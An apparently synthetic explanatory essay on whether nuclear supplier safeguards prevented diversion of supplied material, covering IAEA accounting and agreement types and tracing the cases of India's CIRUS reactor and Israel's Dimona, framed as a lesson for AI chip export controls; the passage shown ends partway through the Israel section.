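# Whether Supplier Safeguards Prevented the Diversion of Supplied Nuclear Material, and What the Record Predicts for Covert AI Programs

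## What supplier safeguards are and what counts as diversion

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections by which outsiders check that nuclear material and plants stay in peaceful use. They grew out of trade. A state selling a reactor, its fuel or its heavy water could ask the buyer to promise not to make weapons with the goods, and could also ask to send inspectors. Supplier safeguards are those an exporter demands as a condition of sale. At first the inspectors were the exporter's own officials. Since the 1960s most have come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna.

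A common reading of the record is that this arrangement worked. On this view, buyers almost never turned inspected supplies into weapons, and states that wanted a bomb used uninspected supplies, stolen designs or plants they built themselves. The question matters for nuclear trade and now also for exports of advanced AI chips, where sellers face a similar choice about what to ask of buyers and how to check compliance.

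### From embargo to inspected exports

An IAEA (1983) booklet on the aims and limits of the agency's inspections traces the word "safeguards" in nuclear diplomacy to November 1945, when the United States, Britain and Canada jointly warned against spreading practical knowledge of atomic energy before safeguards acceptable to all nations had been devised. An American plan to place all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority failed. Until the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain relied on denial, treating the transfer of nuclear technology as a crime. Denial did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949 or Britain from testing one in 1952, and France was well on its way to a bomb of its own.

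President Eisenhower changed course in 1953 with his Atoms for Peace program, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the United States export nuclear materials and plants under safeguards. The reasoning was that if any state with a decent industrial base would get the technology sooner or later, a supplier could at least trade early access for some control over its use. American agreements gave the United States the right to examine a plant's design, call for reports and send inspectors. These rights were new, as earlier agreements between states had relied chiefly on good faith.

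Other suppliers soon entered the market, and not all of them were as careful. The IAEA conceded in 1983 that some exports of the 1950s and early 1960s carried only nominal safeguards or none. Those exports are important in the histories of India and Israel.

From the start, the United States wrote its agreements expecting the IAEA to take over the inspections. An international inspectorate has an advantage over a supplier's own officials because the buyer has less reason to see it as an arm of a foreign government. The IAEA's founders had also expected it to supply or broker nuclear goods, but that never happened, and its work came instead from deals that states had already made with each other. In *IAEA safeguards*, a 1987 retrospective, Grumm, who had run the agency's safeguards department, recalled that in 1959 the safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, with no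 inspectors and nothing to inspect. The first inspection was in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. In a typical handover, the supplier, buyer and IAEA signed an agreement that transferred the supplier's inspection duties to the agency.

### The materials that matter

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, the part that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium with a share well below 20 percent. The IAEA calls uranium at 20 percent and above highly enriched uranium (HEU) and treats it as material that a state could use in a weapon without enriching it further.

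Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel burns, and it stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste in the used fuel until someone separates it, in a step called reprocessing. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so an owner with heavy water and some uranium ore does not need to buy enriched fuel.

The owner of a supplied reactor therefore also needs a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium for a bomb. It often matters a good deal where that plant came from and whether anyone inspected it.

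### Three levels of condition

The weakest condition is a bare peaceful-use pledge, a promise by the buyer that nobody checks. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), an agreement between supplier and buyer may contain an undertaking not to use the goods for any military purpose, and it may also commit the buyer to accept inspection. Early suppliers sometimes asked only for the promise. The wording of a pledge could also leave a loophole, because for years some governments held that using a nuclear explosive for civil engineering, such as digging a harbor, was peaceful. The IAEA later settled on the view that such a device furthers a military purpose, according to Grumm, and its item-specific agreements have explicitly ruled out any nuclear explosive only since 1975.

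Under item-specific safeguards, the IAEA inspects only the plants and materials that a particular agreement lists. Two IAEA information circulars set the rules. INFCIRC/26, which the agency's board approved in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts until the board extended it to larger ones in 1964. INFCIRC/66 replaced it in 1965 and was extended to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968, but never to enrichment plants. Neither circular is binding until a state signs an agreement that incorporates it.

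Coverage under these agreements follows the item. Suppliers usually required inspection of the exported goods and of any weapon-usable material that the buyer produced with them. Plutonium from an inspected reactor is therefore also subject to inspection, even if the uranium came from the buyer's own mines. By the early 1980s, most such agreements also covered plants that the buyer built with transferred know-how. But a state could still legally run an uninspected reactor alongside an inspected one. With the IAEA's consent, it could even remove material from inspection by placing an equivalent amount of uninspected material under inspection instead.

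Comprehensive safeguards close that gap, at least on paper. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. These safeguards agreements follow a 1971 model, INFCIRC/153. The treaty also bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialized equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA inspects the material involved. For some time, this rule still required inspection only of the supplied items and what was produced with them. A 1978 US law made inspection of the buyer's entire nuclear program a condition of export, and Australia, Canada and several Western European suppliers had adopted the same policy by 1983.

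This ranking is based on coverage, and the order can reverse on other points. INFCIRC/66 forbids any military use of the listed items, while INFCIRC/153 forbids only nuclear explosives. Under INFCIRC/153, a state may therefore withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine, subject to an arrangement with the IAEA. A member may also leave the NPT on three months' notice, which would end its comprehensive safeguards. Some suppliers guarded against that with fallback agreements that would keep their own goods under inspection.

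Comprehensive agreements are now the norm. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements of some kind in force in mid-2025. In its conclusions for 2024, the IAEA named only three states where it inspects under item-specific agreements: India, Israel and Pakistan. It found that the items it inspects in all three remained in peaceful use, but that finding does not cover nuclear material or facilities outside those agreements.

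### How the accounts work

Inspection rests on bookkeeping. For each area of a plant the operator adds receipts to the opening stock and subtracts shipments, which gives the stock that ought to be there. Staff then measure what is actually there. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A hypothetical factory that makes fuel containing plutonium starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 95 kg, so its books show 45 kg. The staff stop the process, clean out the equipment and measure 44.6 kg. The 0.4 kg difference is the material unaccounted for.

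Whether a gap of 0.4 kg is worrying depends on two comparisons. The first is with measurement error, because nobody can weigh and sample powders and solutions perfectly. The IAEA expects the error at a plutonium fuel factory to have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percent. For a throughput of 100 kg, that is 0.5 kg, so a gap of 0.4 kg is within the expected error.

The second comparison is with a significant quantity, the IAEA's estimate of the material from which a state might make one weapon. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 percent enrichment, which would need much more work. These planning figures allow for manufacturing losses. The gap in the example is a twentieth of a significant quantity.

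In the early 1980s, the IAEA chose its sample sizes with the aim of catching a diversion 90 to 95 percent of the time while raising false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. If the errors in the factory's accounts follow a normal distribution, a 5 percent false-alarm rate puts the alarm threshold at about 0.8 kg, and a true loss of about 1.6 kg would trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time. Both figures are well below the significant quantity of 8 kg. They would not be in a much larger plant, because the error grows with the amount of material handled and the significant quantity does not.

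A gap large enough to trigger the alarm does not prove diversion. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, gives three possible explanations: someone removed the material, it is still in the plant but was not measured, or it was all measured and measurement error made some of it appear to be missing. A state could also stay under the threshold by taking a little each year, although the inspectors would still have slowed it down.

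Reactors are easier to inspect because their fuel comes in solid assemblies that can be counted, so the material balance should be exactly zero. In a typical research reactor, inspectors aim to detect whether even one assembly is missing. An assembly normally holds no more than 400 grams of HEU. Inspectors also test a sample of assemblies with radiation instruments to check for dummies, and use seals and cameras to monitor stored fuel between visits.

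In 1983 the IAEA aimed to detect a loss of separated plutonium or HEU within two to three weeks. One full stocktaking a year was enough for natural and low-enriched uranium, which need much more processing before they can be used in a weapon.

### Diversion, misuse and two other things

These calculations cover only material that a state has declared. If someone brings undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, irradiates it and takes it out again, the accounts still balance. It therefore helps to separate four acts that people tend to group together as "cheating".

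Nuclear diversion means removing inspected material from its declared peaceful use. Under comprehensive safeguards, this includes removal "for purposes unknown", so inspectors can report a diversion without finding a bomb. Under an item-specific agreement, any military use of the inspected material also counts as diversion.

Misuse means using an inspected plant for undeclared work. The IAEA's example is a state that makes plutonium in an inspected reactor by irradiating undeclared uranium. No declared material goes missing, so inspectors have to catch this by other means, such as cameras, operating records or a check of the plant against its declared design.

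A state can also break a peaceful-use pledge to its supplier that no inspectors were checking, for example by making weapons plutonium in a supplied reactor. Such a case is not evidence about whether inspection works, because no safeguards were in place, though critics of nuclear exports reasonably count it against the exporter.

The last of the four is building an undeclared facility, meaning a plant that a state was obliged to report and did not. A secret enrichment plant in an NPT member without nuclear weapons is undeclared and breaches the state's obligations, but the same plant in a state with only item-specific safeguards may break no agreement and is merely uninspected.

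These distinctions especially affect how one reads the older record. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) traces how the purpose of inspection narrowed. Inspections were originally meant to confirm that inspected items served no military purpose. INFCIRC/153 introduced a more technical aim, the timely detection of diverted material, and until 1991 the IAEA in practice applied it under every type of agreement. Inspectors planned their work around the removal of one significant quantity from a known plant, so when the agency reported no diversion in those years, it meant roughly that it had found no such removal.

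### The claim under test

The World Nuclear Association's *Safeguards to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*, a regularly updated web page from the industry body, states the claim most strongly, saying that since 1970 the safeguards system has "successfully prevented the diversion of fissile materials into weapons". It adds that even the troublesome cases of Iraq, Iran and North Korea involved "no obvious diversion". The IAEA had made a similar case in its 1983 booklet, which reported that nothing in twenty years of inspections had led the agency to conclude that a state had diverted material. The booklet also repeated with approval a saying that "the true risk of nuclear proliferation starts where IAEA safeguards end".

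There are two claims here, that states almost never diverted inspected supplies and that those seeking weapons turned to other routes, which can be called displacement. The booklet's figures support the second claim. At the end of 1982, more than 98 percent of nuclear facilities outside the nuclear-weapon states were under inspection, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were running uninspected plants alongside inspected ones. All four had weapons programs, then or later. Displacement was part of the design, since the IAEA wanted the risk of detection to be high enough that a state set on a bomb would prefer some path other than secret diversion. By that standard, inspection can succeed completely even if the state gets a weapon by another path.

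One reason for caution is that the sources, an inspectorate and an industry association, both have an interest in a clean record. The IAEA's early record also rests on less inspection than the totals suggest. In 1979 its inspectors carried out only 39 percent of the routine effort agreed with NPT states, and in 1981 only about 54 percent. Twice before 1983, the agency had to tell its board that it temporarily could not give the required assurance. Both cases arose under item-specific agreements, and the agency later resolved them. Inspectors also could not search a country for unreported plants. The IAEA later tried to narrow this gap with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and wider access.

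Most buyers of reactors probably never wanted a bomb, so the fact that they didn't divert material is little evidence that safeguards prevented them from doing so. The useful evidence comes from countries that wanted weapons, or came close to wanting them, and had access to inspected supplies. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that safeguards make it much harder to secretly use inspected plants for weapons but cannot stop a state from developing weapons. It also judged that inspectors might prove a violation but could never prove compliance, and thought that ruling out undeclared facilities probably mattered more than further small improvements at declared ones.

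Five questions apply to each of them:

- What did foreign suppliers provide? A research reactor, a power station and a load of heavy water offer quite different opportunities.
- On what condition? The answer may be a bare pledge, item-specific safeguards or comprehensive safeguards, and sometimes it changed after the sale.
- What did inspectors actually check, and how often? A signed agreement is no guarantee of a visit.
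- Where did the weapons material come from, or where was it going to come from? It may have come from supplied and inspected goods, from supplied but uninspected goods, or from home-built plants. Only the first of these counts directly against the claim.
- Who found out? If an intelligence service or a defector exposed the misuse of an inspected plant and the inspectors had missed it, then a clean inspection record elsewhere is worth rather less.

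## India: a supplied reactor covered by a promise but no inspections

India set off its first nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided as foreign aid and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor and heavy water peacefully, but neither country had secured a working right to inspect the reactor. Two other foreign-supplied projects in India, the power stations at Tarapur and Rajasthan, were inspected, which allows a comparison of supplied reactors with and without inspections in the same country.

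### How the reactor came without inspectors

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor modeled on its own NRX, as part of the Colombo Plan, an aid program for Asia. According to the summary in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision. India would provide the site, labor and local materials, and use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The two governments put off the question of fuel. Canadian aid covered $9.5 million of the total cost of about $17 million, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996). The United States supplied about 19 metric tons of heavy water, which is why the reactor's name, CIRUS, ends in "US". The reactor started up in July 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay.

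The American condition was a single clause in a March 1960 contract. India agreed to use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" and not to resell it, as the State Department (1970) reminded its embassy in New Delhi. The clause did not define "peaceful", and the contract gave no one the right to inspect.

Canada did try to add some checks, but late. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records the terms, which Harry Williamson of the Canadian embassy showed an American official in confidence. They were in a February 1960 letter from Canada's envoy to Prime Minister Nehru, offering up to 100 fuel elements. India would keep its own records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together, and the audit would cover only plutonium from the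 Canadian fuel. Since the reactor would also burn Indian fuel, the drafters admitted that nobody could tell which plutonium came from which fuel, and instead gave India the option of selling Canada an equivalent amount.

The American told Williamson he thought this meant Canada had no safeguards at all. Williamson, speaking off the record, largely agreed. The head of Canada's state reactor company had negotiated the deal with Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear program, and Canada's foreign ministry had learned of it only afterwards. When Williamson called again three days later, he was more defensive. He said the 1956 agreement had contained no safeguards, so Canada could not impose them in a supplement. He added that without a deal India would have finished the reactor alone and filled it with Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that it would then break down and embarrass them.

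Once a buyer can make its own fuel for a natural-uranium reactor, the supplier has little left to withhold, so Canada needed to settle the terms of inspection before it built anything. The American official's government was in a weak position to criticize, because less than six weeks earlier it had signed the heavy-water contract, which included a pledge but no inspections.

### From the fuel rods to the test

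Fuel left in a reactor for a long time builds up heavier forms of plutonium, which complicate bomb design, so an operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium removes the fuel early. In May 1964, analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau noted that India was changing the CIRUS fuel core every six months. They thought this interval was short for normal research but the best one for making weapons-grade plutonium, according to NDTV's report on the declassified paper. The analysts had no evidence of a weapons program, though they would have expected to see some if one existed.

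The used fuel went to India's own reprocessing plant, also at Trombay. An American satellite photographed the plant in 1966. India described it as indigenous, but in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, a talk critical of nuclear exports, Leventhal (2005) pointed out that foreign firms had taken part in the project. No supplier's inspectors monitored what the plant produced.

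Canadian officials did visit the reactor, and by June 1968 they were worried. They told American diplomats that India had irradiated some fuel lightly enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium and could make up to 12 kg a year, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). That is one and a half significant quantities. Canada therefore saw warning signs six years before the test, but low burn-up did not violate the 1956 and 1960 terms, and Canada could not force India to explain it.

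By June 1974, Canadian specialists estimated that India had 50 to 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, according to a report from the US embassy in Ottawa (State Department, 1974). The official who made the estimate thought the true figure was near or above 100 kg. Even 50 kg would have been enough for several more explosions.

For a while it was also unclear whether American heavy water was still in the reactor when it made the plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974), an internal memo written that August, urged Washington to clear this up with India. The reactor's design allowed for annual losses of only 0.3 percent. At that rate, about 96 percent of the original water would have remained in 1974, and Leventhal estimated that over 90 percent remained after ten years. India probably could not have run CIRUS without the American water.

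### Whether an explosion can be peaceful

Two hours after the test, India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, called in the senior American diplomat in New Delhi. *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* (Schneider, 1974) reports that Singh described an implosion device fired more than 100 meters underground to keep India abreast of techniques for mining and earth moving. He said India remained "absolutely committed" against military uses, and by this argument it had kept its promise.

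The argument was less odd then than it looks now. American scientists had worked on nuclear explosives for civil engineering, and the Arms Control Association recalls that the US Atomic Energy Commission once considered carrying out such explosions in India, with American devices under American control. As late as 1972, a policy study in Washington raised the idea of offering India this service. India had not signed the NPT, and it had not hidden its interest in nuclear explosives. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi said publicly in May 1973 that her government was studying them. On the day of the test, Schneider (1974) reviewed India's earlier statements in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* and found "no dissimulation".

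But India knew how its suppliers read the promise. On 16 November 1970, American diplomats in Bombay handed the Indian Atomic Energy Commission a written statement. The text is in Sisco's *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972), a State Department briefing file. The Americans held that no one could distinguish the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive from that of a weapon. They quoted the heavy-water contract, named CIRUS, and said that using its plutonium in any explosive would fall outside "peaceful purposes". Indian officials replied that they had no plans for weapons but were free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

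Canada's warning came from a higher level. After officials in Ottawa noticed that India had stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device, according to the records in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Neither supplier followed its warning with a penalty. Nuclear proliferation was a low priority in Washington. In 1972, U.S. intelligence agencies had put the odds that India had decided to test a device at "roughly even", but they let their reporting lapse in the 20 months before the test.

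After the test, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger blamed Canada, telling the press that the material had come from "a Canadian reactor that did not have appropriate safeguards". Artistes pour la Paix's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* quotes the remark with some bitterness. Kissinger did not mention the American heavy water, but Canadian officials made sure that others did. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's staff saw a "compelling political need" to raise CIRUS with India but wanted to wait until Washington had secured new assurances about Tarapur.

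The suppliers' contractual case was weaker than they admitted, because they had sold on vague wording and a seller cannot narrow a buyer's promise ten years later by announcing what it meant. Historians also disagree about whether India then intended to build an arsenal. Jayita Sarkar argues in *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022) that its leaders deliberately kept civil and military uses hard to tell apart, and the National Security Archive dates the basic decision to produce weapons only to the 1980s. India's later use of the reactor matters more in judging whether it kept the promise. According to Dawn, CIRUS went on to make much of the plutonium for India's weapons stockpile, which no reading of "peaceful purposes" covers.

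### The inspected power stations

The United States was far more careful with Tarapur, a power station with two American reactors north of Bombay. In an agreement of August 1963, it committed to supply all the station's enriched uranium for 25 years. In return, India accepted American inspection and promised not to use the fuel or equipment for any military purpose. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971. It also took over inspections at Rajasthan, a Canadian-designed station that ran on natural uranium and heavy water. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974) covered all nuclear material that the station used or produced, from September 1971. The opening inventory, taken before start-up, listed 3,418 fuel bundles containing about 45.7 metric tons of uranium. According to a footnote, two of the bundles had gone from the site to the Trombay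 research center.

In a 1972 annex in Sisco's file, American government lawyers predicted that any plutonium India took from an American-assisted reactor would probably come from CIRUS, because Rajasthan and Tarapur were under inspection and CIRUS had only a promise attached. India did later take plutonium from CIRUS.

In June 1974, officials of Canada's nuclear regulator who had repeatedly inspected the Canadian-assisted sites in India privately told the American embassy that they believed the Rajasthan station had added to India's stock of weapons-grade material. They knew of at least "several" fuel bundles that had come out of the reactor at a burn-up well below 600 megawatt-days per ton. Operators can change the station's fuel without shutting down the reactor, which makes burn-up harder for inspectors to confirm. The president of Canada's reactor company had said publicly that the test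 material could not have come from Rajasthan, but the officials thought this might be true only of the device India tested.

By a rough calculation, India would have needed around a thousand lightly irradiated bundles for one significant quantity of plutonium. A reactor of this kind makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. By the IAEA's inventory, a Rajasthan bundle held about 13.4 kg of uranium, so at 600 megawatt-days per ton it would contain about 8 grams of plutonium. New reactors also discharge some fuel early for ordinary reasons. To be diverted, the fuel would still have had to leave inspection and go through a reprocessing plant. The inspectors' belief belongs in the record because they had been there, but they reported no missing fuel.

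Tarapur showed a different weakness, the supplier's limited power to punish. In 1972, the lawyers could think of only one nuclear sanction that would hurt India, which was to stop supplying enriched uranium. That would have deprived India of up to 400 megawatts of electricity, but it might also have led India to stop paying the $88 million it owed for the first fuel load and the construction loan. Although the lawyers did not spell this out, stopping the fuel could also have ended the inspections, because both rested on the same bargain.

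After the test, fuel deliveries continued for several years with growing friction, until a 1978 American law barred supply to states that refused inspection of their whole program. President Carter approved further shipments in 1980 over strong opposition in Congress, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. IAEA inspectors stayed throughout, and nobody has produced evidence that India used Tarapur plutonium in a weapon. Gary Milhollin, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, told Congress in 1985 that India hoped to reprocess used Tarapur fuel containing two tons of plutonium. He warned that with a measurement error of 1 percent, 20 kg could go missing unnoticed.

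### The missing heavy water

In the 1980s India started three more reactors without inspections: two power reactors at Madras and a research reactor at Trombay called Dhruva. It could keep their plutonium free of any promise by using only Indian fuel and heavy water. In his better-known accusation, published as *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) in the magazine Foreign Policy, Milhollin argued that India did not have enough heavy water to do this.

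Milhollin added up India's heavy water production and known imports, then subtracted what each reactor needed to start and what it lost to leaks. The three new reactors needed about 578 metric tons just to start. Before fiscal year 1984-85, Indian plants had never made more than 50 tons in a year. Counting only heavy water not subject to inspection, Milhollin found that India was 68 tons short in 1983 and 293 tons short in 1985. He put the largest plausible error in his figures at about 60 tons.

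One of the two Rajasthan reactors was idle for much of this period, and India could lawfully have borrowed the uninspected part of its heavy water. That might have covered the shortfall in 1983, but by 1985 India would still have been about 150 tons short. Milhollin concluded that India had either diverted inspected water from Rajasthan or secretly imported some, probably from China. Both governments denied it. India insisted that its own production was adequate but gave no figures.

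Later evidence supports the claim of a shortage but points to other sellers, including the Soviet Union, which Milhollin had ruled out in 1986 because of its good record as an exporter. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water*, business documents of the West German broker Alfred Hempel show that India received at least 80 tons of Soviet heavy water and 26.5 tons of Norwegian heavy water between 1983 and 1989. The documents list cargo weights, flight numbers and, in one case, bribes. An earlier Wisconsin Project study, *Germanys Heavy Water Laundry* (2017), describes how Hempel's firm used German import certificates to buy Norwegian heavy water and then sent it elsewhere.

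The Wisconsin Project is Milhollin's own organization, so its reports do not independently confirm his article. Better evidence comes from Norway's government. Its foreign ministry confirmed that someone had diverted about 15 tons of heavy water in 1983, according to Time's *A Case of Hot Water*. Norway later confronted India with Romanian records of another 12.5 tons that had gone there in 1986. At first Norway's foreign minister allowed that Bombay might have been only a transit point, according to Reuters. The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission rejected the whole charge, saying in Down To Earth's *Absurd charge* that India exported heavy water and did not need Norway's. In 1992 Norway announced that it had no legal way to get the water back.

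The evidence for smuggling is therefore strong, but the known shipments total about 107 tons, little more than a third of the 1985 gap, and some of them arrived after that year. The Chinese sale and any transfer of inspected heavy water from Rajasthan remain guesses. Such a transfer would be the one clear breach of safeguards in the Indian record. Norway's heavy water also went to Israel, under a different kind of agreement.

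### What the suppliers changed

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, and later with Pakistan. The Soviet Union replaced some of the lost supply but insisted on inspection. Milhollin judged the Soviet conditions on heavy water for the second Rajasthan reactor to be stricter than Canada's conditions on the first. One supplier's embargo could not stop a buyer that had other suppliers, and the next step was for exporters to agree on common terms.

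The main nuclear exporters, who became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London in 1975 and published shared guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to require inspection of the items on a common list and to exercise restraint in exporting the most sensitive plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India*, the list covers reactors and their materials, as well as equipment and technology for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production. At first members could still sell to a state that kept other plants uninspected, but in 1992 the group made comprehensive safeguards a general condition of supply. Members carry out the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through their own export laws.

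The United States had acted earlier with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, the law that applied to Tarapur. Leventhal thought the law would not have existed without CIRUS. It also tightened control over reprocessing. A buyer needed American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, and officials reviewing a request had to give the most weight to whether Washington would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the buyer could turn the material into a bomb. Milhollin testified in 1985 that reprocessing mattered so much because a state holding used fuel was at least months from a weapon, but one holding plutonium metal might need only seven to ten days. Officials soon disagreed over whether a government's friendliness and stability, as in Japan's case, could count as a form of warning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said no, and the law's text favors that view because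 its drafters treated political reliability as a separate factor.

The test may also have helped the NPT. O'Mahoney (2020) found that it energized the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada, who threatened to withhold supplies from states outside it. Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the treaty within about two years. India stayed outside it and accepted a long American embargo, until President Bush and Prime Minister Singh agreed in 2005 to resume trade. The suppliers exempted India from their rule in 2008. CIRUS kept running until 2010 and never came under IAEA inspection.

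### Scoring the case

The CIRUS reactor counts as supplied but uninspected. India broke its peaceful-use pledge, at the latest when it put plutonium from the reactor into its arsenal, but it did not divert inspected material. The case is still not a success for safeguards, because supplied goods made the bomb possible and the foreign officials who noticed the light irradiation of the fuel had no power to act on it.

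It is harder to judge whether the inspections at Tarapur and Rajasthan pushed India toward CIRUS. India might well have chosen CIRUS even if no reactor had been inspected. It had been running since 1960, more than a decade before Rajasthan, and it was far better suited to producing weapons-grade plutonium than Tarapur, which needed imported fuel and had to run steadily for long periods to sell electricity.

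The 1980s offer better evidence of displacement. By then India had power reactors under inspection and was short of heavy water, yet it chose to start three reactors outside inspection. It supplied them with domestic heavy water and, according to the Norwegian evidence, smuggled imports. India would have had little reason to do this if it had seen inspection as an empty formality.

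## Israel: uninspected supplies and disputed losses

Norwegian heavy water reached Israel more than twenty years before any is known to have reached India. It was meant for a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, that the IAEA has never inspected. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so the history of its program comes mostly from declassified American records, French officials and a few Israelis who have spoken about it. According to these sources, France supplied both the reactor and the plant that extracted its plutonium, and Israel assembled its first nuclear devices just before the June 1967 war.

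### Why Israel bought from France

Israel first asked the United States. In July 1956 Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired Israel's atomic energy commission, requested help with a 10-megawatt natural-uranium reactor and ten tons of heavy water for it. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was willing, but wanted a new agreement with stricter safeguards than Israel had accepted for research, because such a reactor could make plutonium. Israel dropped the request once it was clear that Washington would insist.

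This is unusually direct evidence of displacement. A supplier made inspection a condition of providing a plutonium-producing reactor, and the buyer went elsewhere, which was possible only because another supplier was available.

Shimon Peres, the official who ran Israel's defense ministry, had already been courting France. In September 1956 the French agreed in principle to sell Israel a small research reactor, without reprocessing technology. France, Britain and Israel then attacked Egypt in the Suez war and faced Soviet nuclear threats. Afterwards France was willing to sell much more. In October 1957 Peres signed a deal for a reactor on roughly the same scale as G-1, a plutonium-producing reactor at Marcoule in southern France. French help also included fuel, equipment and training.

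A French company, Saint-Gobain, built the reprocessing plant under a separate contract. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), the company kept working after President de Gaulle ended his government's part in the project in 1960. It finished the plant, deep underground, around 1965, and Israel reportedly began producing plutonium the next year. In 1986 Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy when the complex was built, confirmed that it was a weapons project from the start.

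Perrin's account gives reason to doubt the French assurances. In December 1960, after American intelligence had identified the site, France's foreign minister told his American counterpart that France would supply the uranium and receive any plutonium. French officials added that France and Israel had agreed on exclusively peaceful use and that French inspectors would visit. Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, also said that returning the plutonium was a condition of the uranium sale, but he qualified this with "as far as we know". Israel never returned any spent fuel. If there was a peaceful-use pledge, at least some of the people who arranged the sale can't have expected Israel to keep it.

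The IAEA could not inspect the reactor without Israel's consent, and France had not made inspection a condition of the sale. President Eisenhower wanted Israel to invite the agency in, but he had only weeks left in office and did not force the matter. In January 1961 Ben-Gurion refused international safeguards "until all reactors are treated as equals", and objected especially to Russian inspectors. The IAEA's 1961 inspection rules would have covered the reactor at its declared size of 24 megawatts, had Israel consented. Ben-Gurion's public promise of peaceful use was awkward for the American mission in Vienna, which had been arguing against Soviet and Indian delegates who held that a government's assurance was a sufficient safeguard.

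### Norway's unused right to inspect

Bergmann wanted to buy twenty tons of heavy water cheaply and, if possible, without safeguards. His friend Gunnar Randers, who ran Norway's atomic energy institute, wrote in August 1957 that Israel needed the water for a 40-megawatt "production reactor", so Randers had a fair idea of what he was helping with. He was ready to be "creative" about safeguards, but Norway's foreign ministry insisted on them and Israel accepted.

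The agreement of February 1959 covered twenty tons and included a peaceful-use pledge and a right of inspection. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (1959) records that Norway could also end the sale if Israel broke the safeguards article, and that the two governments could later transfer the inspections to the IAEA. On paper, these terms were much better than those Canada and the United States had obtained over India's CIRUS reactor.

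But Norway also had reasons to keep the sale secret. The producer, Norsk Hydro, had backed out because it feared losing Arab customers for its fertilizer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*. Another Norwegian company, Noratom, bought back heavy water that it had earlier sold to Britain and had it shipped to Israel from there, which avoided the need for a Norwegian export license. A government that had gone to this trouble was unlikely to press Israel on inspections. The Norwegians did tell an AEC official about the deal in June 1959, but the memo stayed with mid-level officials at the State Department and the AEC, and senior officials did not see it until December 1960.

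After the press exposed Dimona, Washington pressed Norway to use its inspection rights. Jens Christian Hauge, a former defense minister, went to Israel in 1961. He inspected barrels of the Norwegian heavy water, took samples and concluded that all was peaceful, according to Bergensia's *How Norway Spread Nuclear Weapons*. The Wisconsin Project's *A Heavy Water Whitewash* notes that this was Norway's last inspection and that it came two years before the reactor started. Hauge could confirm that the heavy water was still there, but the pledge also covered the plutonium that Israel would make with it, and none had been made yet.

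The United States sold Israel another 3.9 tons of heavy water between 1959 and 1963. This sale also came with a peaceful-use pledge and a right to inspect. The Wisconsin Project calculated in *Heavy Water Cheaters* that the two supplies together could keep Dimona running indefinitely at its declared power.

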